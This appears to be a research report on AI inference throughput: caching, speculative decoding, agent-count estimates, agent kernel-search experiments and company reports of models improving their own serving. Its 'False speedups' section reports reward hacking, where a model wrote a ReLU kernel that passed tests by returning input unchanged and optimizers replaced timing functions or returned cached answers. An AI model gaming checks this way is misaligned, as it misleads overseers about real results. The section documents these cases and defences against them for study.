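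Alternatively, a laboratory can run prefill and decode on separate groups of chips and tune each group for its own bottleneck. The KV cache then has to move from the prefill chips to the decode chips, and errors in the transfer can be hard to notice. In one test with a shared input of 127,500 tokens, the model answered only 2 of 128 retrieval questions correctly because parts of the cache had ended up in the wrong places. After a fix, it answered all 128 correctly. Quilici and colleagues point out that the broken version would have looked fast in a test that measured only speed.

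### Smaller weights and smaller caches

The table shows how quantization, the use of fewer bits per number, affects loading. With 400 users, halving the bytes per weight raises throughput by a factor of 1.8, from 206,000 to 374,000 tokens per second, but with 2,000 users it does not change it. In practice, quantization can also help large batches, because many chips do arithmetic faster at lower precision.

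Low precision introduces rounding error, which can make the model worse at its work. The effect varies by model and task, so a laboratory has to test each case. Low precision also creates more opportunities for software errors. On one AMD chip, serving software for the model MiniMax M3 read 8-bit cache values in the wrong number format, which corrupted the values before the model used them.

The KV cache can shrink as well. Kimi K2.6 uses multi-head latent attention, which stores one compressed vector per token instead of the full keys and values. This greatly reduces how much data the chip must load, but attention then needs three to four times as much arithmetic during decode. Other models limit some layers to recent text or give them a fixed-size memory. Developers normally have to build in such features before training, so they do little to help a team serve a finished model more cheaply.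 Cache quantization is easier to add after training.

A smaller cache saves more when the text is longer. At 8,000 tokens, each user's cache takes about 280 megabytes. Halving it would raise throughput at 400 users by only about 10%, because the weights make up most of what the chips load. At 128,000 tokens, each cache takes about 4.5 gigabytes, so the caches of 110 users are together as large as the whole model.

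### Prefix caching

Agents need long contexts because each request repeats the session's entire history. In the sessions that SemiAnalysis recorded for *AgentX*, the median request contained 142,000 tokens and the median reply 444. Without some way to reuse earlier computation, the chips would spend nearly all their time reprocessing that history.

Prefix caching keeps the KV cache from one request to the next, so the model processes only the new tokens. Agents mostly add to the end of their histories, so well-tuned systems can read more than 90% of the input from the cache. In Epoch AI's 8,000-token case, removing 95% of the prefill would raise throughput at 2,000 users from 667,000 to about 1.07 million tokens per second. The saving is much larger for long histories, where prefill accounts for most of the work.

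A saved history is useful only while it stays in memory. *AgentX* includes a test of DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model with 1.6 trillion weights, on two NVIDIA chips. The B300, which has 50% more memory than the B200, served 384 sessions at once, with 91% of the input already in its own fast memory. The B200 served 196 sessions, with 73% of the input in fast memory. It loaded nearly 20% more from ordinary computer memory, which is slower than fast memory but faster than recomputing. In a separate test on AMD hardware, reloading a history of 32,000 tokens took 0.32 seconds, while recomputing it took about 2.5 seconds. When developers added this kind of reloading to vLLM, another open-source serving program, for DeepSeek V4, output throughput rose by 82% compared with recomputing histories that no longer fit.

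Prefix caching doesn't help with text the system has not seen, such as the fresh context of a new sub-agent. Saving to the cache too often can also reduce throughput. An AMD program lost 17.5% of its throughput on traffic that never reused anything, until its developers made it save less often. Caches can also expire during long pauses. *AgentX* caps pauses at five minutes, which is also how long Anthropic keeps a cache by default. An AI research worker that waits hours for a training run would probably lose its cache and have to process its history again, but only once per experiment.

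### Speculative decoding

In speculative decoding, a small draft model generates several tokens and the main model checks them all in one pass. If the main model accepts three of them, one load of the weights has produced at least three tokens. Epoch AI estimates that good implementations triple decode throughput at a fixed batch size. Prefill gets no faster, so the overall gain is 1.6 to 2 times.

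The formula gives a similar result. If each load serves three tokens, data loading for 400 users drops from 1,069 to about 356 milliseconds. Arithmetic, which takes 600 milliseconds, becomes the bottleneck, and throughput rises from 374,000 to 667,000 tokens per second, or 1.8×. At 869 users or more, arithmetic is already the bottleneck, so speculative decoding doesn't increase throughput. It can reduce throughput, because the main model does extra arithmetic to check proposals that it then rejects.

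The vLLM team measured the gain from speculative decoding for a single user of DeepSeek V3.2 on eight B300 chips. When a draft model proposed one token per step and the main model accepted about 90% of these tokens, speed rose from 125 to 234 tokens per second, close to the expected factor of 1.9. Since the main model checks every token, a correct implementation does not reduce output quality. But the draft model must predict the main model well, and the vLLM team had to train a custom one for MiniMax M2.5.

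### From tokens to agents worldwide

Epoch AI scaled its fitted model up to all the GB200 and GB300 chips that NVIDIA had sold by the end of 2025, about 3.4 million chips with roughly 40% of the computing power of the world's AI chips. The number of agents is the total output divided by 35 tokens per second, the lowest speed that Epoch AI considered acceptable for a user. The last column uses the same output per chip for the hypothetical laboratory described earlier, which assigns 1,000 chips to workers that need 100 tokens per second each.

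| Input length | Output tokens per second, all chips | Agents at 35 tokens per second | Output per chip | Workers in the invented laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 20 billion | 570 million | 5,800 | 58,000 |
| 25,000 | 6 billion | 170 million | 1,700 | 17,000 |
| 128,000 | 500 million | 14 million | 150 | 1,500 |

The agent counts assume that all of these chips serve a model like Kimi K2.6, with none used for training or experiments, and that every agent writes without a break. They also assume that each request produces 1,000 tokens and that the chips process its whole input from scratch. Leading companies' models may need much more compute than Kimi K2.6, and Epoch AI guessed that GPT-5.5 was significantly larger.

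Making the input 16 times as long cuts the number of agents a chip can serve by a factor of 40, because attention computation grows with the square of the input length. Chunked prefill, 4-bit weights and speculative decoding each give at most a twofold gain in the 8,000-token case. A laboratory that runs long-lived agents could therefore gain more from shortening their histories than from any one of these techniques, if the agents work as well with less text.

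Prefix caching is the main exception, since it removes most of the rereading that makes the bottom row so low. Long histories would still slow generation, because even with no prefill, the chips would have to load a 4.5-gigabyte cache for every token. At the bandwidth Epoch AI found real systems achieve, a rack could then write about 39,000 tokens per second, or three times that with speculative decoding, compared with the fitted figure of 400,000 for 8,000-token inputs. By this calculation, a token written at the end of a long history still takes 3 to 10 times as much chip time as one written after an 8,000-token input.

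The choice of model matters about as much. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) estimates that the AI chips that manufacturers can build from 2025 through 2027 could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents on the most capable models. The same chips could run about 1.9 billion agents on DeepSeek V4 Pro.

### How much better code alone could add

Epoch AI fitted its model to 111 benchmark runs of Kimi K2.5, which appears to have the same basic design as K2.6. The chips achieved about 65% of their rated arithmetic speed and 30% of their rated memory bandwidth, and each token took a further 5 milliseconds. For a fixed model and precision, better low-level code could therefore make arithmetic-limited work at most about 1.5 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.65) and bandwidth-limited work at most about 3.3 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.30).

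The real limits are lower because chips rarely reach their rated arithmetic speed, even on large, simple calculations. The 30% also includes the time chips spend sending data to each other, and faster kernels would not recover all of that time.

Kernel improvements alone therefore can't sustain the serving loop for long. In the earlier worked example, each round of research at e = 1 brought another 25% gain. Two such rounds would use up the headroom in arithmetic (1.25² is 1.56), and between five and six would use up the headroom in bandwidth. The example assumed that serving could improve fourfold, which is more than low-level code could deliver even for bandwidth-limited work.

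Kernel improvements also appear to help most when a chip serves few users at once, which is the least relevant case for running a big workforce. With DeepSeek V3.2 serving one user, the vLLM team gained 28% by combining many small operations into a few larger ones, because starting each operation had taken longer than the operation itself. A large batch spreads such fixed delays over many users. Similar changes for Qwen 3.5 gained about 10% with 256 requests running at once.

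The bound does not apply to techniques that avoid work, such as prefix caching, or to time that chips lose while they wait for other parts of the system. *AgentX* found a lot of such waiting. SGLang was compiling a new kernel for almost every new context length. Developers made one kernel handle all lengths, which raised throughput by 27% with 384 sessions running. In a setup with separate chips for prefill and decode, they stopped copying prompts that nothing used, which raised decode throughput per chip by 13%. Developers of Dynamo, NVIDIA's software for directing requests to chips, gained 22% by handling cache records in batches. These gains come from different systems, so the percentages can't be multiplied together.

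These examples come from public software, some of it still immature for long agent sessions. A laboratory may have fixed the same faults in its private serving system long ago. Better code must also keep the answers correct. NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM, another serving program, can choose automatically among several versions of a kernel, and it had been choosing some corrupt ones. Five of seven *AgentX* runs crashed before the developers removed the corrupt versions.

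### Fast agents or many agents

In the batch-size table, cutting the batch from 869 users to 100 makes each user's output 42% faster but reduces the rack's total output by 84%. A laboratory that wants the most work from its chips would avoid such small batches unless its agents had to work strictly one step after another.

The Next Web's *OpenClaw creator's $1.3 million monthly OpenAI bill reveals the real cost* gives a rough idea of what faster inference costs. Peter Steinberger, an OpenAI engineer, ran about 100 coding agents for 30 days on OpenClaw, his open-source AI assistant, and OpenAI covered the $1.3 million bill. The agents made 7.6 million requests and used 603 billion tokens, or about 79,000 tokens per request. Steinberger said that turning off fast mode would have lowered the bill to about $300,000. The Next Web calls this a 70% saving, though the figures imply 77%. Depending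 on which percentage is used, the same budget would have paid for about 330 or 435 agents at standard speed.

Fast mode costs 4.35 times as much per agent. With the exponents in Davidson and Houlden's simulations (0.3 for the number of workers and 0.5 for their speed), it would be the better use of a fixed budget only if it made each agent at least 2.4 times as fast. This calculation assumes that prices reflect chip time, but they may not, because companies can charge extra for speed.

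OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) describes a service that runs GPT-5.6 Sol at up to 750 tokens per second, up to 14 times the standard speed. The service runs on Cerebras chips, so the gain comes at least partly from hardware. OpenAI's researchers often start a batch of experiments in the evening and review the results the next morning. The company expects the faster model to allow several rounds in a working day, which is possible only if the experiments themselves are short.

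### Benchmarks that count agents

Older benchmarks of AI hardware mostly used single requests of fixed length. Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) introduced a benchmark that directly measures how many agents a system can serve. It replays recorded sessions in which coding agents fixed problems in public software. The sessions run for up to 200 rounds, and requests average about 27,000 tokens. The test keeps doubling the number of agents until the system misses a target for speed or waiting time, then searches for the highest number that meets both. At the slowest level of service, 75% of requests must run at at least 20 tokens per second, and 95% must start producing output within 10 seconds. Higher levels require 60 and 180 tokens per second.

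In its own account of the launch results, NVIDIA lists targets of 30, 100 and 300 tokens per second. At 30 tokens per second, with agents running DeepSeek V4 Pro, it reports:

| | GB300 NVL72 | H200 (previous generation) |
|---|---|---|
| Agents per chip | 57.5 | 1.4 |
| Agents per megawatt | 61,400 | 2,600 |

The benefit is about 24-fold per megawatt, compared with 41-fold per chip, because each new chip draws more power. The megawatts cover only the GPUs and their memory. A real data center also has to power processors, networks and cooling, so it would host fewer agents per megawatt.

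These results fit Epoch AI's model quite well. At 25,000 tokens of input, the model implies an average of about 50 agents per chip at 35 tokens per second. Part of the agreement is luck, because DeepSeek V4 Pro uses more weights per token than Kimi K2.6, which lowers the measured number, while prefix caching and pauses for tools raise it.

*AgentX* uses much longer histories, with a median input of 142,000 tokens. Its 393 sessions come from SemiAnalysis' own staff, who used Claude Code for programming, research and other office work. The benchmark preserves the timing and the pattern of repeated text but replaces the content with synthetic text. About 44% of the sessions used sub-agents. Pauses between rounds, mostly while tools ran, had a median of 3.8 seconds. Because of its longer inputs, an AgentX session probably uses far more chip time than an AA-AgentPerf session, so agent counts are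 hard to interpret without knowing the length of the agents' histories.

Both benchmarks replay old sessions and check accuracy separately, rather than having agents complete new tasks, so they cannot show whether a cheaper setup would make an agent take more steps to finish its work. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) found that across 3,208 models, the price of AI output of a given quality fell by about half in a year, but the price per completed task stopped falling because reasoning models used more tokens per task. If AI research workers follow the same pattern, a laboratory could serve many more tokens per chip and still finish few additional tasks.

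### New chips and better software

The comparison between the GB300 and the H200 reflects differences in both hardware and software. NVIDIA submitted a tuned setup for the GB300, while Artificial Analysis built the H200 setup and warned that it might have more room for improvement. NVIDIA attributes the GB300's lead partly to the fast links between 72 chips and partly to software that spreads the model across them and computes with fewer bits.

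In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents rose 4.6-fold in a year, while computing power measured in 8-bit arithmetic rose 2.6-fold. The estimate combines chip sales with an index from Li's *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (2026), which compares chips by their memory and the links between them as well as by arithmetic speed. Capacity per unit of computing power therefore rose about 1.8-fold, as one would expect if buyers moved to chips with more memory and faster links.

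None of that growth counts toward a loop that runs on fixed compute, even though a 4.6-fold increase equals almost seven successive software gains of 25%. A growing AI workforce is therefore very weak evidence that the AI workers have reduced the compute each of them needs.

Tests that change only the software, not the chips or the model, provide better evidence, and the vLLM and *AgentX* measurements include many. They show gains ranging from a few percent for a typical kernel to about 80% for keeping histories that would otherwise be lost. The gains tend to be largest soon after a new model comes out. Artificial Analysis saw serving setups for DeepSeek V4 Pro improve almost daily after its release. When the larger Kimi K3 appeared, it did not fit on a single B200 server, and vLLM could not at first combine speculative decoding with the method it used to split the model across servers. Each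 new model or chip brings new inefficiencies for engineers to remove, so they may keep improving serving for years even though there is little room for improvement on any one model.

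## Experiments in which AI agents search for faster inference code

Inference code could run somewhat faster on current chips, but the serving loop works only if AI workers can find the improvements themselves. Researchers have mostly tested this ability on kernels, because a program can automatically check and time a new kernel.

Nearly all of these experiments share one design. An agent starts from a correct but slow version of an operation, usually written in PyTorch, a library for building neural networks. The agent tries to write a faster kernel, and a separate program runs both versions on the same inputs. If the outputs match within a small tolerance, the program times the new kernel on a real chip. The result is saved, and later attempts build on the best kernels so far.

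Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve was a prominent early example in 2025. A language model proposed changes to programs, automatic tests scored them, and the system kept the best programs to modify further. In Google's own infrastructure, AlphaEvolve sped up an attention kernel for inference by 32% and found a better rule for assigning jobs to machines, which recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources. Google could choose to use these two gains to run more AI workers. AlphaEvolve also sped up a matrix multiplication kernel by 23%, which cut the training time of Google's Gemini models by 1%. This gain belongs to the training channel.

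### How benchmarks score a kernel

KernelBench, a widely used benchmark, has 250 problems that range from single operations to complete models. It scores a kernel by its speedup over PyTorch. A large speedup may only mean that the PyTorch version was slow, so Lin, Modi and colleagues (2026), in *SOL-ExecBench*, instead measured how close a kernel comes to the limits of the hardware. Their 235 problems come from 124 AI models and run on NVIDIA's B200 chip. For each problem, they calculated a "speed-of-light" time, T_SOL, from the arithmetic and data loading that the operation requires. The score is

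score = (T_b − T_SOL) ÷ [(T_k − T_SOL) + (T_b − T_SOL)]

where T_k is the time of the new kernel and T_b the time of an optimized baseline. A kernel that matches the baseline scores 0.5, and one that reaches the hardware limit scores 1. At 0.75, the kernel has eliminated two-thirds of the baseline's excess over the limit.

Lin and colleagues found almost no correlation between speedup over PyTorch and distance from the hardware limit (r = 0.10). A kernel could run ten times as fast as PyTorch and still take more than ten times the minimum time the hardware allows.

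### CompoundingKernel

*CompoundingKernel* (Qu, Wang et al., 2026) describes an Amazon system that ran over a thousand agent sessions at once on SOL-ExecBench. Each problem has one controller agent and its own archive of every correct kernel found so far. The controller reads the archive, picks a kernel to build on (or asks for a new design), and writes a direction for a "child" agent to follow. The child edits and compiles the code, tests it on a B200 GPU, and stops at its first correct kernel. Programs outside the model determine whether the kernel is correct and record its speed. Other agents look for faults in the surrounding software. People approve those agents' fixes and choose which kernels to submit.

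All controllers and children ran Claude Opus 5.5, which did not change during the search. The agents started with no example kernels and never saw an official score, but the model had been trained on public code and the agents could read the web.

The benchmark's official site marked a kernel correct for each of the 235 problems. On the 209 problems with public results, the kernels ran 4.40 times as fast as the baseline on average (geometric mean), with a median of 3.78. The average speedup was 9.19 times for low-precision operations and 3.62 times for groups of operations that agents had to combine. The speedup was below 1.5 times on 21 problems, and on two of those the kernel was slower than the baseline. On November 11, 2026, the system ranked first on all three public leaderboards, with an average score of about 0.84 across the 209 problems. Earlier that year, Recursive's *First Steps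 Toward Automated AI Research* had reported raising the best average score on all 235 problems from 0.699 to 0.754.

The speedup of 4.40 is consistent with the limit of 1.5 to 3.3 on gains from better low-level code, because that limit applies to working serving systems, whereas the speedup is measured against the SOL-ExecBench baseline. Agents that could use only PyTorch and standard Python packages produced that baseline, and a perfect kernel would be about 10 times as fast on ordinary operations and 38 times as fast on low-precision ones.

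The first 2% of tested kernels produced 81% of the total gain in score, and the first 15% produced 93%. These figures exaggerate how much progress slowed, because the score flattens near the hardware limit and many later attempts went to hard problems with little room for improvement. Still, returns to repeated work on the same kernels clearly fell fast.

A search that built only on the fastest version would have missed some of these gains. On one problem, when the best path had reached 9.71 times the baseline speed, the controller started a redesign of the attention step. The first attempt ran at only 1.52 times the baseline, but two attempts later the new design reached 13.97, and later versions built on it reached 27.36. On about a third of the problems, the path to the best kernel included a version at least 10% slower than the fastest one at the time.

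### Does the search need more agents?

Qu and colleagues also tested whether the AI controller was better than a simple program at choosing what to try next. The program used upper-confidence-bound tree search, which applies a fixed formula to balance a kernel's speed against how often agents have already built on it. Both had 24 hours on each problem and used the same kind of child agents. The controller found the faster kernel on 35 of 38 problems, and its kernels were 14% faster on average.

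The controller had also made 2.4 times as many correct attempts as the program. After an equal number of attempts, the controller was ahead on 15 problems and behind on 23. Its advantage therefore came from keeping more agents busy, while the program narrowed its search and waited for whole batches to finish.

In *AgentDiscover* (2026), an agent that ran its own search also beat fixed search algorithms, and at lower cost. The paper gives a different explanation, that the agent could see the whole search, whereas a fixed algorithm would show it only a few candidates. Qu and colleagues have the better evidence for their own system, because they compared the two methods at equal numbers of attempts. But more attempts do not always produce better results. In one of Qu and colleagues' early tests, on four problems with unequal budgets, OpenAI's Codex made four to seven times as many kernels as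 its rivals and did not outperform them.

The number of attempts depended heavily on how fast the system could measure them. Each GPU could run only one agent's test at a time, since another program on the chip would distort the timing. Early in the run, about five requests were waiting for each GPU, yet the GPUs were busy only about 13% of the time, because each agent reserved a GPU while its code compiled on an ordinary processor and while a command shell took 12 to 15 seconds to start. A software update moved compilation out of the reserved period and cut the shell's startup time to milliseconds. With the same GPUs and number of agent slots, the system then tested 3.6 times as many kernels per hour.

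Qu and colleagues conclude that the rate of reliable measurements, not the number of agents, limited the search. They inferred this from the queues and from the effect of the update, which made several changes at once. They did not test it directly by varying the number of agents.

If they are right, the value of an extra worker depends on the test system's capacity. Suppose 100 agents each submit four kernels an hour for testing, or 400 in total, but the test chips can handle only 300 an hour. Adding 25 agents would lengthen the queue without producing more results. If an update raises capacity 3.6-fold, to 1,080 tests an hour, the original agents can run all 400 of their tests, and 25 more agents would raise the total to 500.

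In the growth models, this is a shortage of experiment compute, but it seems much easier to relieve than a shortage of chips for training experiments. Most of the idle time came from poor software, and agents wrote the fixes. The tests also take fairly little compute. *KernelOPT* (2026) describes a search over 270 problems that took about 1,100 GPU-hours. Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, ran its agents on all 235 SOL-ExecBench problems with 27 B200 chips. A large laboratory could add this many test chips without noticeably reducing its other work.

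### Teams, instructions and specialized models

Extra agents can also help by trying different approaches. *KernelArc* (2026) reports that on one of only four test problems, a single agent stalled at a score of 0.441, while several agents working in parallel reached 0.546. This appears to be one of the two problems on which CompoundingKernel, with far more agents overall, ended slightly below the baseline. A larger system therefore does not guarantee a better kernel on any particular problem.

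Giving agents more human guidance has helped surprisingly little. Qu and colleagues ran two groups of agents on all 235 problems for about 23 hours. One group had to read reference documents that were optional for the other, and its kernels were about 2% slower, a difference that could easily be chance. *Make this forward pass as fast as possible* (Barber, 2026) describes a stronger result from the developers of Together Compiler, which uses agents to write inference kernels. Giving the agents a knowledge library lowered their speedups by 25–31% in the same working time. Expert-written strategies also did worse than a one-sentence request to make the model run as fast as possible.

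Written guidance can help agents when the hardware is unfamiliar. In tests on Arm processors, *KernelShift* (Huang, Du and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a list of common mistakes in using a new set of matrix instructions. With the list, the agents' kernels ran about twice as fast, but still reached only 17% of the speed of expert code, up from 8%.

Most of these systems use a general model without further training. In *KernelZero*, Ke, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instead trained two small models together. One invents programming problems that target the second's weaknesses, and the second learns to solve them by writing kernels. The training rewards speed only once the kernels are reliably correct. On KernelBench's single-operation problems, the resulting 7-billion-weight kernel writer produced a correct kernel on its first try 75.8% of the time and solved every problem within ten tries.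 It also beat Claude 4.5 Sonnet at writing kernels in CUDA, NVIDIA's language for programming GPUs. A laboratory could run many copies of such a small model in place of one large model, though a high rate of correct kernels does not mean the kernels are fast.

### False speedups

A search that tests thousands of kernels will also find mistakes in the test. The simplest such mistake is a slow baseline. *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested kernels written by seven models, with five tries per problem and no search. Under KernelBench's standard rules, the kernels from the best model, GPT-5.5, ran 1.43 times as fast as PyTorch. The figure fell to 0.88, slower than PyTorch, after the paper switched on a faster arithmetic mode that PyTorch users can enable with one line of code and added stricter tests of correctness. On problems with heavy matrix arithmetic, most of the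 drop came from the fairer baseline.

The stricter tests caught a different kind of error. One problem was to implement ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. KernelBench's test inputs contained no negative numbers, so GPT-5.5 wrote a kernel that returned its input unchanged whenever the input had the shape used in the test. It passed with an apparent speedup of 374×. Zhang and colleagues now also test kernels on negated, enlarged and shrunken inputs.

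Huang and colleagues show that the measured speedup depends heavily on the baseline, even when the kernels are correct. Within 40 tool calls, the best agents ran at 2.74 times the speed of a general-purpose library, ncnn, but at 0.70 times the speed of kernels hand-tuned by Arm's engineers. Across 79 problems, the agents gained least where the existing code was strongest. The code in a leading laboratory's serving system is probably closer to Arm's than to ncnn's. Agents can still improve on good public software, though. Databricks reports that its agents wrote kernels for Qwen 3.5 122B that were 1.8 to 5.2 times as fast as the best in vLLM.

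Agents have also exploited the timer. When Lin and colleagues ran an AI optimizer on their benchmark, they flagged 14.5% of its submissions for reward hacking, which means raising the score without doing the intended work. Some kernels moved work to places where the timer did not measure it. Others computed the answer once during the correctness check and then returned a saved copy, and others replaced the timing functions. In one case, the first run produced the right answer, but the later timed runs did no work.

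SOL-ExecBench now gives the kernel fresh copies of its inputs at new memory addresses for every timed run, checks that the timing functions are intact, and has a language model inspect the code. Cursor notes that the benchmark also rejects any result faster than the hardware allows. In the kernel searches of *Stateless Language Agents* (2026), agents may not run or read the evaluation program, and doing either voids the attempt.

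A kernel can be wrong even when the agent that wrote it did not cheat. Qu and colleagues note that a faulty kernel usually returns plausible numbers. Their kernels have a median length of about 7,000 lines, too long for people to audit at the rate agents write them, so their system tests each new leading kernel on extra input sizes and extreme values. One leading kernel failed because its arithmetic was too imprecise for longer inputs. Fixing it cut its speed from 5.73 to 4.17 times the baseline, but later versions built on the corrected code reached 15.20 times the baseline.

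Tests cannot prove that a kernel is correct on every input. Qu and colleagues found no mathematical proof tool that could handle the newest chip instructions. *AI as a Compiler* (Costa, Castes and colleagues, 2026) has since extended one such tool to cover those instructions, with some limitations.

Random variation in timing also causes false gains. *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026) found that run times in long agent sessions often varied by more than the 3% typical of KernelBench, and therefore used medians instead of means. The risk grows with the number of attempts. If 1,000 kernels had the same true speed and the random timing error had a standard deviation of 3%, the kernel with the best measured time would look about 10% faster than average. Timing the leading kernels again removes most of this error.

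All of these checks use time on the test chips, so better checking leaves less time for new attempts. When CompoundingKernel's agents ran the extra correctness tests themselves, the tests took about a quarter of the reserved GPU time. Qu and colleagues then limited automatic checks mostly to new leaders, and the checks still covered about 95% of those leaders. A larger workforce would need more chip time for both checks and new attempts.

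### From a faster kernel to a faster model

A model runs many operations, so speeding up one of them has a smaller effect on the whole. If an operation takes a fraction f of the run time and becomes s times as fast, then

overall speedup = 1 ÷ (1 − f + f ÷ s)

For an operation that takes 30% of the time, a fourfold speedup gives 1 ÷ (0.7 + 0.075), or about 1.29.

| Share of run time | Kernel 1.5× as fast | Kernel 4× as fast | Kernel takes no time |
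|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.03× | 1.08× | 1.11× |
| 30% | 1.11× | 1.29× | 1.43× |
| 60% | 1.25× | 1.82× | 2.50× |
| 90% | 1.43× | 3.08× | 10× |

The same arithmetic applies to AlphaEvolve's training result. Making a kernel 23% faster cuts total training time by 1% if the kernel accounts for about 5% of that time.

Huang and colleagues had an agent using Claude Fable 5.1 rewrite 18 matrix multiplication kernels for two small language models on an Arm processor. On their own, the new kernels were about 1.5 times as fast as the existing ones. In the complete models, they sped up prefill by a factor of 1.30 to 1.57 but decode by only 1.04 to 1.10, because decode depends more on memory bandwidth than on arithmetic. AI research workers would probably get a speedup closer to the decode figure, since most of their input is cached and skips prefill. However, GPUs that serve large batches may behave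 differently.

A kernel that runs faster when tested separately can still make the whole model slower. *LLM4LLM* (Zeng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a convolution kernel that was much faster in a separate test, where it had to read its inputs from slow memory. In the real model, the previous layer had just left those inputs in fast memory, so the kernel lost its main advantage. Other kernels passed the separate test but crashed in the model, or worked only during prefill.

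Zeng and colleagues therefore accept a kernel only if it speeds up the complete model. Under this rule, their agents sped up all ten models tested, including Qwen3-32B, which ran 2.55 times as fast on an NVIDIA H100. But these speedups are relative to PyTorch's basic mode, which runs operations one at a time without the optimizations of a serving system, so a company that already uses such a system would gain much less.

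Qu and colleagues plan to test their kernels in serving software. They expect a smaller gain than on the benchmark because such software already uses tuned kernels. Benchmarks cannot measure the gain in a laboratory's private system or show how the laboratory would use the saved chip time.

The experiments allow a rough estimate of e, the size of each round's gain relative to the one before, for a workforce that works only on improving kernels. In the controller comparison, 2.4 times as many attempts produced 14% faster kernels. In the Arm tests, raising Claude Sonnet 4.6's budget from 40 to 100 tool calls made its kernels 23–25% faster. At these rates, 25% more search makes kernels about 3–5% faster. If kernels take half of the run time, total output rises by about 2–3%, so e is roughly 0.1. The laboratory's first 25% gain in workers would then grow to only about 28% after all later rounds.

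This estimate assumes that the test system keeps up and that the added workers return to the same kernels. The workers would probably gain more from operations that nobody has optimized yet, or from a newly released model, where the first few attempts bring most of the improvement.

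## Company reports of models improving their own serving

The most direct evidence about a lab's private serving system comes from the company that runs it. In April 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 had helped make its own inference cheaper, and in July it reported the same of GPT-5.6 Sol. Companies that serve open-weight models to paying customers have published similar accounts, some with more technical detail.

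### What GPT-5.6 Sol did

OpenAI's engineers ran GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, the company's coding agent, and used it on four parts of the serving system.

One of the areas GPT-5.6 Sol worked on was load balancing. OpenAI routes each request to a site based on location, free capacity and chip type. Within a cluster, it spreads requests over many copies of the model based on how busy each copy is, how long the input is, and which copy already holds a useful cache. Each copy then divides its work among chips, parts of the model, and the cores of each chip. An uneven split at any level leaves some hardware idle while requests wait elsewhere. GPT-5.6 Sol analyzed production traffic, found imbalances that engineers had missed, and helped test new routing strategies. OpenAI says that load balancing alone "dramatically reduced" serving costs, but gives no figure.

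The model also worked on the forward pass, the computation that turns an input into a prediction of the next token. It looked for work that the chips could do in advance, skip, or run in parallel. It then rewrote the production kernels. It could do this partly because OpenAI had trained it to write kernels in Triton and Gluon, two open-source programming languages that OpenAI maintains. OpenAI credits these rewrites and the model's other kernel work with the 20% cut in serving costs.

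GPT-5.6 Sol improved the small draft model that proposes tokens for it to check in speculative decoding. It designed and ran hundreds of experiments on the draft model's size, structure and features. It also launched and monitored the training runs, and intervened when hardware failed or training became unstable. The improvements raised token-generation efficiency by more than 15%.

The last part was configuration, which includes batch size, how the model is split across chips, and how the KV cache is handled. The best settings depend on prompt and answer length and on how much of the input is already cached. Engineers had relied on rules of thumb because there were too many combinations to test systematically. With GPT-5.6 Sol, they could generate and test settings for each kind of workload. OpenAI gives no figure for this gain either.

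OpenAI says its model "autonomously" rewrote the kernels and intervened in the draft model's training. It describes load balancing and configuration more as work that its staff did with the model's help. Even for the kernels, OpenAI does not say who chose the targets or whether an engineer reviewed the code before it went into production. The company uses tools such as FpSan, an open-source "floating-point sanitizer", to help check the kernels, but it has not published how many faulty ones these tools caught or missed.

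OpenAI also changed its harness, the software that connects the model to its tools. The harness now cuts off tool output at 10,000 tokens by default and loads tool descriptions only when the model needs them. It adds new material only at the end of an agent's history, which keeps the cache valid. These changes reduce the chip time each agent needs, but OpenAI does not measure the reduction or say that GPT-5.6 Sol came up with the changes.

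### From percentages to workers

A 20% cut in cost allows 1.25 times the output for the same money, and a 15% gain in token-generation efficiency allows at most 1.15 times. If the gains don't overlap, together they allow at most about 1.44 times the output, equivalent to a 30% cut in cost. The hypothetical laboratory with 20,000 AI workers could then run up to about 29,000 for the same money.

The combined gain from these two steps is probably smaller. The 20% applies to the whole cost of serving, but a better draft model speeds up only decode. If decode accounts for a share f of the cost that remains after the kernel work, then

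combined gain = 1.25 ÷ (1 − f + f ÷ 1.15)

| Decode's share of serving cost | Combined gain | Workers in the invented laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.29× | 25,800 |
| 50% | 1.34× | 26,700 |
| 75% | 1.39× | 27,700 |
| 100% | 1.44× | 28,800 |

OpenAI does not show that the gains are separate. If the same improvement is part of both figures, multiplying them counts it twice. But the calculation also leaves out load balancing and configuration, so all four steps together could have saved more than 30%.

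The figures also exclude the chip time that GPT-5.6 Sol and its experiments used, though this hardly matters for a large company. If a company serves its models on 100,000 chips, a 20% saving frees 20,000 of them. A search that occupied 1,000 chips for a month would then save as much chip time as it used within a day and a half. At a laboratory with only 1,000 inference chips, this would take five months.

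### Do two reports show compounding?

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) gives the earlier account, published three months before the one on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had been splitting the requests on each chip into a fixed number of chunks so that large and small requests could run side by side, but no fixed number suits every mix of traffic. Codex analyzed several weeks of production traffic and wrote rules that divide the work according to the requests that arrive. Token generation became over 20% faster. If total throughput rose by the same amount, the invented laboratory could run 24,000 workers instead of 20,000.

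In logarithms, the July gain of 1.44 is twice the April gain of 1.2. If the two gains came from successive rounds of the serving loop, e (the size of each round's gain relative to the one before) would be about 2, well above the threshold of 1.

But this calculation attributes everything OpenAI achieved by July to the April saving. The kernel experiments suggested that e is roughly 0.1 for a workforce that works only on kernels. At that value, a 20% larger workforce would have found a further gain of about 2%, so nearly all of the reported 44% July gain would have happened without the April saving.

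The April saving may not have let OpenAI run any extra AI workers, either. More capable models are often slower to serve, and OpenAI used the new load balancing, along with other changes, to run GPT-5.5 at the same speed per token as GPT-5.4. So at least part of the saving went toward serving a better model rather than running more workers.

GPT-5.6 Sol's stronger engineering ability compared with its predecessor, including special training in writing kernels, better explains the July gain. If so, the improvement came mostly through the training channel. Each new model also introduces new inefficiencies, so part of the July gain may have only restored efficiency that OpenAI lost when it switched models. The April and July gains therefore can't simply be multiplied to get a total of 1.73.

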